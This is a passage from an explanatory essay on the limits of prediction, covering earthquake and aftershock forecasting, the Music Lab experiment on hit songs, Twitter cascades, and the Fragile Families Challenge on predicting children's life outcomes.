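Here a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each one-point increase in magnitude makes quakes about ten times rarer. The world has about 1,500 quakes of magnitude 5 or more a year, which implies about 150 of magnitude 6 or more and 15 of magnitude 7 or more, close to the actual numbers. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, but a numerical one that anyone can check.

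The Gutenberg-Richter law becomes less reliable when seismologists have to estimate its b-value from small quakes in one region. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) reports 722 quakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in part of Central Asia over 14 years and estimates b at 1.42. That implies about one quake of magnitude 6.5 or more in the period, whereas a b of 1 would imply about seven.

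The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 that aftershocks die away in a regular manner. In the modern form of his law, the rate t days after the main quake is

rate = K ÷ (t + c)^p

where K measures how productive the sequence is, c is usually a small fraction of a day and p is close to 1. If there are 100 aftershocks a day after one day, there will be about 10 a day after ten days and one a day after a hundred. The decline is slow enough that days 10 to 100 bring as many aftershocks in total as days 1 to 10, about 230.

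Together, the two laws give the probability of an aftershock of a given size or larger within a given period. Suppose Omori's law predicts 100 aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the coming week. With b equal to 1, one of them should reach magnitude 6 on average. If the quakes occur independently, the chance of at least one that large is 63 per cent, and the chance of one of magnitude 7 or more is about 10 per cent.

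Aftershocks don't occur independently, because they trigger aftershocks of their own. The standard model, ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), adds a constant background rate to the contributions of all past quakes, which fade over time by Omori's law and with distance. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that agencies in California, Italy, New Zealand, Japan and Switzerland have adopted the model. It also tests the model's daily forecasts against Californian records by simulating each day 10,000 times. The actual number of quakes fell within the expected range on 88 to 96 per cent of days, depending on the catalogue, compared with about 95 per cent for a perfect model. The model performed worst on the days with the most quakes, when people most need forecasts.

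Igilik found the same weakness in Central Asia. Of 2,448 combinations of map square and week, six had three or more quakes. ETAS forecasts that treated the quakes within a week as independent predicted only 0.72 such cases. Letting the counts vary more widely around the same average raised the prediction to 4.45. Igilik attributes the extra variation to what the forecaster can't observe, such as the state of the faults and the movement of fluids.

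These models are poor at yes-or-no prediction. In *EPBench* (2025), a benchmark for short-term prediction, about 90 per cent of ETAS alarms were false. Neural networks raised far fewer false alarms but were also too inaccurate to be useful.

### AI and aftershocks

In 2023 UC Santa Cruz announced a neural network that beat ETAS on catalogues of about 10,000 quakes or more. In a broader test, Stockman and colleagues tried five other networks on Californian data, and none outperformed ETAS overall. The networks did about as well as ETAS in quiet periods but worse after large quakes, probably because they did not account for the size of past quakes. An earlier benchmark had made such networks look better by excluding the period around Japan's magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier.

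AI tools have a clearer advantage in speed. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* (2025) reports that they forecast about as well as ETAS, which can take hours or days to run on an ordinary computer.

AI can also improve forecasts of where aftershocks will fall. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, trained a network called QuakeGen on 2,046 aftershock sequences from around the world and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. For each test sequence, QuakeGen received the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks and generated 100 possible continuations. After the magnitude 7.5 quake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, the aftershocks followed a line about 150 kilometres long. QuakeGen reproduced the line, while the USGS's operational model spread them over a broad circle. In two regions of southern California, QuakeGen matched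 versions of ETAS tuned to each region. It forecast too few aftershocks for the largest quake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka.

ETAS has nine parameters, and neural networks with vastly more have so far forecast about as well. Zhu also notes that catalogues with up to ten times as many small quakes have brought only limited gains to statistical forecasts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that catalogues contain little more information about the next quake and that better forecasts will need other data. Models based on stress and friction use other data, but they seldom beat ETAS on new quakes. They need a map of how the fault slipped in the main quake, and several different maps can fit the same recordings.

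### Small slips and large ones

Seismologists disagree about whether better data would ever make it possible to predict individual earthquakes. In 1997 Robert Geller, Yan Kagan and two colleagues argued that it would not, because any small quake has some chance of growing into a large one, depending on fine details of the rock over a huge volume. Under the Gutenberg–Richter relation with b equal to 1, quakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. If large quakes start exactly as small ones do, a slip that has reached magnitude 4 therefore has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching magnitude 7. Even someone who detected every quake at its start and issued a warning at magnitude 4 would raise 999 false alarms for each large quake. The warning would also leave almost no time to act, since a magnitude 7 rupture lasts only about twenty seconds.

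Nothing distinguishes a foreshock from an ordinary quake until the larger one arrives, as Owen (2023) explains in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* A magnitude 7.3 foreshock struck off Japan two days before the Tohoku earthquake, but its size and timing still came as a surprise.

The argument does not prove that a quake's final size is undetermined when it starts. A rupture stops when it meets rock that is too strong or carries too little stress, and that rock is there before the quake begins. There is some evidence that seismologists can learn about it. *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area* (Schorlemmer and Wiemer, 2005) found that the mix of sizes among tiny quakes at Parkfield over the previous decades marked out the area that broke in 2004. The paper was published after the quake, and its finding indicates where a fault will break but not when.

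Other seismologists think large quakes do have warning signs, but instruments miss them. In laboratories, blocks of rock pressed together slip slowly and then faster before they fail. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) reports that machine learning can estimate the time to failure from the sounds the samples make. But experimenters can load the same small sample repeatedly, while a natural fault may produce one large quake in a century. The slow phase lasts only about a microsecond in experiments, although it might last much longer on an uneven natural fault.

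### The two-hour signal

In 2023 two French geophysicists, Bletery and Nocquet, claimed in *Science* to have found a precursor to large earthquakes. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) describes their method and answers their critics. They collected 3,026 GPS records, with a position every five minutes, from the 48 hours before 90 quakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had already begun to slip where the quake later started. They multiplied this expected movement by the measured one, which gave a positive result when the two agreed and a negative one when they disagreed, and added up the results. The total wandered randomly until about two hours before the quakes and then rose. Of 100,000 sets of records from random times, only 0.03 per cent showed a similar rise.

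Bletery told Space.com, in *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*, that instruments would have to be about 50 times more sensitive to detect the signal before a single quake. Averaging 3,026 records would make up for this if their noise were independent, since it would cut the noise about 55-fold. But GPS stations near each other use the same satellites and share errors from satellite positions and weather, so averaging doesn't cancel those errors.

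Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis with the published data, and the signal vanished when they subtracted the noise common to each network. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this but argued that the subtraction might also remove real slip, because it erased an artificial precursor they had added to real noise. With noise from other periods, however, the subtraction usually made the added signal easier to see, so their argument is weak.

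Their better evidence is that the rise is strongest when they assume the correct location for each quake and nearly the correct direction of slip. Shared noise should not favour either. But when they randomly reassigned the expected movements among the stations that recorded each quake, 6.5 per cent of the shuffles gave a rise at least as strong as the real one. This is much weaker support than the earlier figure of 0.03 per cent. The signal also weakens greatly without the three quakes that contribute most to the total. They conclude that their tests support a precursor but don't prove one.

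Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. Data from 24 stations showed a rise over several hours before the quake. The rise remained after they subtracted shared noise, and it was larger than any at 192 random times. But the quake struck at 1:17 Universal Time, and the team had processed each day's data separately, which can leave a jump at midnight. When they processed the two days as one continuous record, the rise disappeared. Only some of the 90 quakes in the original study struck near midnight, so such jumps can't explain the whole signal, but the Türkiye case shows that a false precursor can pass most of the tests that Bletery and Nocquet relied on.

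Parkfield is the best direct test of slow slip before a quake, and the instruments there detected none before the one in 2004. Slow slip might still be detectable before larger quakes, because their precursors could be larger. Even then, false alarms would make prediction hard. Suppose future instruments could detect the two-hour signal on a single fault, and noise produced a similar signal in only 0.03 per cent of two-hour periods. A year has 4,380 such periods, so there would be about 1.3 false alarms a year. On a fault with one large quake a century, there would be about 130 false alarms per quake.

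## Hit songs and shared posts

Seismologists can't rerun the last century at Parkfield to see whether the earthquakes would come at the same times, but social scientists have done something similar with pop songs.

Publishers and record companies often misjudge what will be a hit. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine trying to persuade a Harry Potter fan that the book could just as easily have flopped. The fan can always reply that it had what readers wanted, even if the publishers couldn't see it. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication. The book's success would be due to the book itself if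 it became a hit every time, and partly to luck if it became a hit only sometimes.

### One list of songs, eight histories

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a small online market that ran in several parallel versions. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them from an American website for teenagers, visited a site offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The bands were so obscure that, in a survey, about as many visitors said they had heard of real bands from the same pool as said they had heard of a band the researchers had made up (14 per cent).

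The site sent about a fifth of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned each of the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and its visitors came from the same pool.

The team ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1 the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In experiment 2 they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made the counts much harder to ignore.

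Each song's success was its market share, its downloads divided by all the downloads in that world. Its appeal was its market share in the independent group, where nobody could follow anyone else. To measure inequality, the team used the Gini coefficient:

G = average difference in share between two songs ÷ (2 × average share)

G is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets all the downloads. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share across every possible pair of worlds (eight worlds make 28 pairs). If a song took 8 per cent of downloads in four worlds and 2 per cent in the other four, its share would differ by 6 points in 16 of the pairs and be the same in the other 12, for an average difference of about 3.4 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs.

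Songs' shares of downloads would differ a little between worlds even if nobody saw the download counts, because an average song had only about 17 downloads per world in experiment 1. As a baseline, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group of about 1,400 people into two random halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

### What happened to the same song

Success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with download counts than in the independent group, in both experiments. Salganik and Watts give figures for how strongly visitors followed the counts:

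| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the songs | random | most downloaded first |
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality (G) in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any world in experiment 1. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in experiment 2, though a difference that large had about a 6 per cent probability of arising by chance. The audiences also differed (36 per cent of visitors were female in experiment 1 and 74 per cent in experiment 2), so the order of the songs may not explain the whole change.

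The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. In The New York Times in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for appeal but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10 per cent for a song picked at random.

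Even with a better theory of music or teenage taste, a forecaster could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become popular, because the worlds had the same songs, the same rules and, on average, the same kind of listeners. They differed in who happened to arrive first and what those people happened to click on. For anyone forecasting before the launch, those differences are noise, and rerunning the market measures that noise directly.

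Songs' ranks were much steadier when averaged over many histories. The correlation between songs' average ranks over the eight worlds of experiment 1 and their average ranks in experiment 2 was 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). A record company can't average this way because each song it releases has only one history.

Salganik and Watts then repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people who were older and more international, in two worlds and an independent group. Inequality was about the same as before. Unpredictability was lower, perhaps because these visitors played twice as many songs and so were less likely to miss a good one. Their tastes also differed: "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with younger listeners but came fifth and sixth with the older ones. A forecaster can learn about an audience's tastes in advance, so the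 part of a song's popularity that depends on them is not luck.

### Cumulative advantage

Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for the mechanism by which things that are already popular attract more people because they are popular. Even a simple version produces unpredictable outcomes. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and every newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. The shares swing widely at first and then settle, because the thousandth download hardly changes them. But they can settle anywhere, and a final share near 10 per cent is as likely as one near 50 or 90. Someone who knew the rule perfectly could forecast that the shares would settle, but not where.

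The effect of an early accident in the urn never goes away, but it doesn't keep growing as a small error in a weather forecast does.

Real listeners also have their own tastes, which pull the shares back. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that these tastes usually outweigh social influence in the end. An inferior option can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first arrivals happened to choose it. If newcomers give equal weight to the crowd and to their own taste, 55 per cent of them will choose it, which is below its current share, so its lead shrinks.

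With equal weights, the gap between the option's share and its natural 15 per cent shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people who have chosen. If the first 100 people gave the option 95 per cent, its share will be about 55 per cent after 400 people and still about 23 per cent after 10,000. If people put a weight w on the crowd, halving the gap takes 2^(1/(1 − w)) times as many people. That is four times as many for equal weights and about a thousand times as many for a weight of 0.9 on the crowd, in which case most songs would be forgotten long before enough people had chosen.

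Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The later half matched the independent ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In experiment 1, the average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected from independent listeners. In experiment 2, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for independent listeners, so the correction was slower where the download counts were more prominent.

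In a related experiment, Salganik and Watts had swapped the download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count and the least popular at the top. Visitors who arrived after the swap downloaded the formerly most popular song more than the formerly least popular one in both worlds, by 99 to 58 in one and 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment with seven pairs of pictures, songs and texts. The weaker item in each pair started ahead, but the stronger one eventually overtook it in all seven.

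These results weaken the claim that hits are arbitrary in the long run, but they don't make a launch much easier to forecast. Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people's own tastes are fixed and that unpopular options stay available, whereas bookshops stop stocking books that don't sell. In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) used Spotify data to study how people influence one another's listening. They argue that influence can widen what people listen to, until the collective outcome no longer follows from what they liked at the start. Creators also respond to popularity. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* reports a large online experiment (2026) in which popularity ratings set off cumulative advantage and left the market less diverse.

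Market designers can also reduce the noise. In an experiment by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, some ways of organising a market made popularity more predictable and kept it closer to quality, even though people could still influence one another.

The size of the effect also depends on who is choosing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models. Each simulated listener had an invented background and favourite genres, picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Among the eight models that answer without reasoning first, unpredictability was more than twice the human level. Among the five that reason first, it was only slightly above the human level on average. Popularity did not reliably move back towards appeal, as it had among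 people. The comparison is rough, because people heard the songs and the models only read the words, but it suggests that luck plays a larger part in a market when its members are more inclined to follow what is already popular.

### Luck and skill on Twitter

Music Lab had 48 songs and about 14,000 visitors. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues looked for the same limit in one of the largest records of human choices then available. When someone posts a link on Twitter, followers may retweet it to their own followers, and the resulting chain is called a cascade. The researchers tried to forecast a cascade's size before it began.

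They separated skill, meaning any stable feature of the post or its author that affects success, from luck, meaning randomness unrelated to those features. Their measure of luck is

F = variance in success among cases with equal skill ÷ total variance in success

F ranges from 0, where skill alone determines success, to 1, where luck alone does. A perfect forecaster who knew each case's skill would score an R² of 1 − F, so F is the irreducible share of the variation described in the first section.

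Nobody can observe skill directly, so the team approximated it with facts about posts and people. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week. Fewer than 3 per cent of the cascades reached ten retweets.

Facts about the content, such as the site, the subject and the time of posting, gave an R² close to 0. Adding how well the same link had done before left it below 0.05. Basic facts about the poster, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the poster's past success, measured as the average number of retweets for their last 200 tweets, raised R² to 0.42. On the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available, R² reached 0.48. That average alone did almost as well as all the features together.

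Martin and colleagues read this plateau as a sign that much of what remains is luck. The plateau is suggestive, but their data on content were crude. The models used a link's topic, inferred from the words of its title, but not the article's text or images, so they would probably have missed anything there that makes people share it. A poster's past success also isn't purely a measure of skill, since someone who got lucky once may have kept the followers.

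### A simulated Twitter

To find out how well a perfect forecaster could do, the team built an artificial network of 7 million users, with a few accounts that had enormous followings, as on Twitter. One user starts a post, and everyone who receives it passes it on with a fixed probability. The post's contagiousness, written R₀, is the average number of new people each sharer passes it to. The team ran each combination of starting user and contagiousness 1,000 times, for 8 billion runs in all. Those 1,000 runs differ only by luck, because everything a forecaster could know beforehand was the same.

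When every post was equally contagious and cascades were about as large on average as the real ones, the perfect forecaster reached an R² of 0.93. All the predictable variation came from who started the post. When contagiousness averaged 0.20 and varied by 15 per cent between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact contagiousness.

It seems odd that forecasts should get worse when there is more to know. Martin and colleagues think the reason is that more contagious posts have larger and more variable outcomes. A simple case shows the effect. If everyone has about the same number of followers, a cascade reaches 1 ÷ (1 − R₀) people on average, and

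typical deviation ÷ average size = √(R₀ ÷ (1 − R₀))

This ratio is 0.5 when R₀ is 0.2, 1 when R₀ is 0.5, and 3 when R₀ is 0.9. The change was much sharper in the simulated network, probably because a slightly more contagious post is more likely to reach one of the huge accounts.

In another test, all posts were again equally contagious, with an R₀ of 0.3, but the forecaster had only rough estimates of that value. R² was about 0.8 when the estimates were typically off by 20 per cent, and below 0.6 when they were off by 30 per cent. A forecaster who knew that the posts were all alike could have ignored the estimates and scored as well as before. Better knowledge could therefore recover this loss, but not the fall from 0.93 to 0.60, at least in the simulated world.

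### Is the limit real?

Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably not far above the 0.48 they reached, and lower for systems with poorer data. They acknowledge that the simulation is a dramatic simplification. Its users have unlimited attention, respond to each exposure in the same way and don't form close groups of friends. A more realistic network might have a higher or lower limit.

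Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that how far a post spreads depends heavily on the rule for passing it on. They placed 1,000 copies of a language model on a network and told each copy how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. They asked the model the same question 200 times, which would not work with a person, to measure its probability of sharing in every situation that could arise. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the probability was at most 1 per cent. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post. Calculations that used only the fraction predicted the wrong cascades. Those that used the full measurements predicted the average size well, including the point at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network.

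The errors in that experiment came from a gap in structural understanding, which measurement closed. But many of the cascades began with dozens of agents at once, so the luck of individual decisions largely averaged out. Luck averages out less for a tweet, which begins with one person.

The choice of R² also matters, because squaring the errors gives rare, very large cascades enormous weight. If a model misses by 3 retweets on each of 999 posts and by 3,000 on the thousandth, that last post accounts for 99.9 per cent of the squared error. A score that weighted posts more equally might make cascades look more predictable, but most people who ask about hits want to forecast the very large ones.

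### Waiting for the first results

Forecasts improve greatly once a few results are in. Film studios have long known that a film's opening weekend predicts its total takings well, and cumulative advantage explains why. In Music Lab's second experiment, according to Hashemi and colleagues, the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted a song's later popularity there better than its appeal in the independent group did, although that group had about 1,400 people. In experiment 1, where the download counts were less prominent, appeal was the better predictor.

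Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, found a similar improvement in forecasts of a cascade's shape, using about 58,000 social media cascades. When less than 30 per cent of a cascade was visible, between 51 and 72 per cent of forecasts came within a fifth of the true value. When 50 to 60 per cent was visible, more than 80 per cent did. But while a cascade is still spreading, nobody knows what fraction of it has already happened. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by using only what is visible 30 minutes after a post appears. The method is meant to help people decide which rumours to check first.

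Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and distinguish it from true forecasting because it doesn't show how to make a hit. But meteorologists also peek, since every weather forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere, and nobody expects them to forecast a storm from the climate alone. A fairer comparison with weather would be a forecast made a week after a song's release, and social forecasts look much better by that standard. A forecast that late would not have helped MCA, though, because it had already spent most of its $2.2 million.

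## Children's lives

Music Lab tested how much of a song's success was luck by releasing the same songs in eight separate worlds, but researchers can't do the same with children. To study children's lives, Matthew Salganik, one of Music Lab's designers, and his colleagues gave many teams of researchers the same data about the same families and asked them to predict the same outcomes. If every team failed, a poor method would be a less likely explanation than if only one did.

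### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers and the children themselves, tested the children's vocabulary, measured their height and weight, and recorded the condition of the home. By 2020 social scientists had published more than 750 papers using the data.

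In 2017 the study team had collected the answers for age 15 but had not yet released them. It gave the participants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of those families. The task was to predict the outcomes for the other half. This was easier than a true forecast, because the teams could learn from other children of the same generation who had already turned 15. In the end, 160 teams sent in valid predictions. The best R² for each outcome was:

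| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship (such as going without food or a doctor for lack of money) | 0.23 |
| School grades | 0.19 |
| Grit (a score for perseverance) | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Main caregiver took job training | 0.05 |
| Main caregiver lost a job | 0.03 |

Even for grades, the best model's typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

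*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning entry for grades, grit and job loss, which came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team dropped variables that hardly varied or were mostly blank, then turned each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into a separate yes-or-no variable. This left them with 24,866 variables, almost twelve for every child in the training data. Team members then built four sets of predictions and averaged them, giving more weight to those that had done better on a practice set.

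The organisers compared the entries with a much simpler model, an ordinary regression on four variables chosen by an expert on families: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This model was only slightly less accurate than the best entries, and it beat many of the 160. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he had expected machine learning to do much better. When he gives talks on the Challenge, he first asks the audience to guess the accuracy, and data scientists usually guess higher than social scientists.

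For every outcome, the teams' two most different entries were also closer to each other than the best entry was to what actually happened. Nearly all the teams did well on the same children and badly on the same others, so the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

The teams' shared errors are weaker evidence than they seem that some lives are inherently unpredictable. A forecaster with little information keeps squared error small by predicting close to the average, which produces large errors for anyone far from it. Suppose that 6 in 100 families face eviction and every team, whatever its software, gives every family a 6 per cent chance. The squared error is 0.0036 for a family that keeps its home and 0.88 for one that loses it. All the teams would miss the same families whether the variables contained too little information or the teams had too few children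 to learn from.

Sara McLanahan, a leader of the family study since the 1990s, thought the explanation could be either that luck matters a great deal in people's lives or that social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She said it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Forty families

To find out, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children because their grades had turned out much better or worse than the winning model predicted, and some because it had got their grades about right. The interviewers worked in pairs, and the one who led the conversation didn't know how the child had done.

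Some of the causes they found arose after the data stopped at age nine. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood with two working parents. Then, after the age-nine survey, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

A boy given the pseudonym Charles went to school online, usually from the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average was 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. Part of the error arose because one term's grades are a noisy measure of how well a child does at school.

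Other causes were present before age nine, but the survey did not record them. Lola's mother was dabbling in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Her grandparents let the family use their address to enrol her in a better school, and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. Lola's average was 3.75, compared with a predicted 3.04.

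Some survey questions covered the right subject but too coarsely. When asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. The model could not distinguish her from children who had chosen the same answer because of much milder troubles.

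These cases match three of the sources of noise in the first section: later shocks, unmeasured influences and errors in measuring the starting state. They don't show how much each source contributes. People can usually find a reason for a child's grades once they know the grades, and some children keep up their grades after losing a father. The interviews also can't rule out learning error. A better model might have predicted that Lola would do well from the answers her family did give.

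In their interviews, Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra survey questions that they think would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing facts differed from child to child. If the survey had overlooked one big influence on most children's grades, 40 long life-history interviews would probably have revealed it.

### Too many questions, too few children

A model can learn the average outcome among children with the same answers only if its training data include enough of those children. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible sets of answers, about one for each of the 2,121 children whose outcomes the teams could see. The survey had 12,942 variables. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

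A model therefore has to learn about each child from others who are only partly similar, and must assume something about which differences matter. Lundberg and colleagues work through a generous example. Suppose an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and knew that only single variables and pairs of them affect grades. The model would still have to estimate

1,000 + (1,000 × 999) ÷ 2 = 500,500

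numbers from 2,121 children. Machine-learning methods can set most of these numbers to zero, but they have to guess which, and with so few children they often guess wrong. Some entries in the Challenge had an R² close to 1 for the children they had learned from and close to 0 for the rest.

Physicists avoid this problem because their theories supply much of what they would otherwise have to learn from data. An astronomer can predict the Moon's path without observing thousands of solar systems, since Newton's law specifies which facts matter and how to combine them. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has comparable knowledge of how lives unfold, and are unsure that anyone ever will. A better theory of childhood would mainly reduce learning error, and would not have enabled the teams to predict that Bella's father was going to die.

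Asking more questions could make the problem worse. One child in the interviews had a wealthy family in another state as mentors, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. A survey covering every such influence would need many more variables, most of them relevant to only a few children.

Salganik doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make much difference, because going from four variables to 13,000 had improved predictions so little. That is a reasonable guess, but the 13,000 variables could also contain plenty of useful information that models can't extract from only 2,121 children. Salganik was less sure how much a much larger number of families would help. Researchers can't expand the study a hundredfold to find out, since keeping even 4,000 families in a survey for 15 years is very hard.

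### 484 outcomes

The Challenge's organisers might have picked six outcomes that were unusually hard to predict. To check this, Cantrell and colleagues, whose height predictions appeared in the first section, used data from the same study in October 2026 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The outcomes ranged from whether the teenager ate breakfast on school days to how dark the inside of the home was.

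For each outcome, the team tried up to 15,160 models, combining 17 model types with different settings and ways of choosing variables. The whole search would take one machine about 40 days. With so many models, some would do well by luck, so the team chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another. They then compared it with a model that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome.

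The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median gain over the one-variable model was only 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. A few outcomes did much better than the rest:

| Outcome at age 15 | Best procedure (R²) | One variable (R²) |
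|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Eight of the ten most predictable outcomes described the teenager's body. Most of the outcomes in the table change slowly, and the study had already measured them, or something close to them, when the child was younger. Predicting them is like forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Extra variables improve the prediction of height more than the others, but nearly all of that improvement comes from knowing the child's height at nine as well as the sex (see the first section).

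Outcomes that concerned only the parents had a median R² of 0.11, against 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. The parents may lead more settled lives. The survey had also asked the parents many of the same questions before, but Cantrell and colleagues found that this could not explain the whole difference. Scores that combine the answers to several questions had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for single answers, as one would expect if random influences on separate answers partly cancel out.

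On the five outcomes that the two projects share, the automated search did about as well as the Challenge's winners, so it's unlikely that the other predictions were poor only because no expert had worked on them by hand. But the search used just half of the families, because the team is keeping the other half for a final check. It also left out some newer methods, such as TabPFN, an AI model trained on a very large number of other data tables before it is applied to a new one. Such a model might need data on fewer children, because it has already learned something about what relations in a table usually look like. Cantrell and colleagues don't know how well it would do here.

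### Can anyone know the ceiling?

Lundberg and colleagues expect most predictions of this kind to stay inaccurate. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable. They split an outcome into what a model predicts now, three kinds of possible improvement, and a remainder:

outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from measuring the outcome better + gain from measuring the inputs better + true randomness

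Hennessey's case shows how better inputs could help, since a fifth answer option on the question about her mother might have separated her from children with milder troubles. Charles's grades over a whole year would have been a better measure of the outcome. On this view, much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error is reducible. Only true randomness is irreducible, and nobody can measure it until every other source of error is gone. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers can't know how close they are to the ceiling. They worry that people who believe lives are unpredictable will give up on predictions that could help prevent harm.

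Some of this dispute is about words, since Lundberg and colleagues call error irreducible only for a given outcome and set of variables. Researchers can sometimes measure this narrower ceiling without a model, by comparing pairs of children who gave identical answers. Half the average squared gap between their grades equals the irreducible error, because both grades vary independently around the same average. Researchers could find plenty of such pairs if the survey had only four questions. With 20 yes-or-no questions and evenly spread answers, they could expect only about two matching pairs among 2,121 children, and with 12,942 variables they would find none. Yan and Rahal are right that nobody knows the ceiling for the Challenge's data.

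The true ceiling on R² for grades could be 0.25 or 0.60. It could be higher still with the genetic and geographic data that the organisers removed to protect the families' privacy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adds that these families were poorer than most and that adolescence is an unsettled time of life. A study of Americans in their forties reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages but predicted total income and employment poorly.

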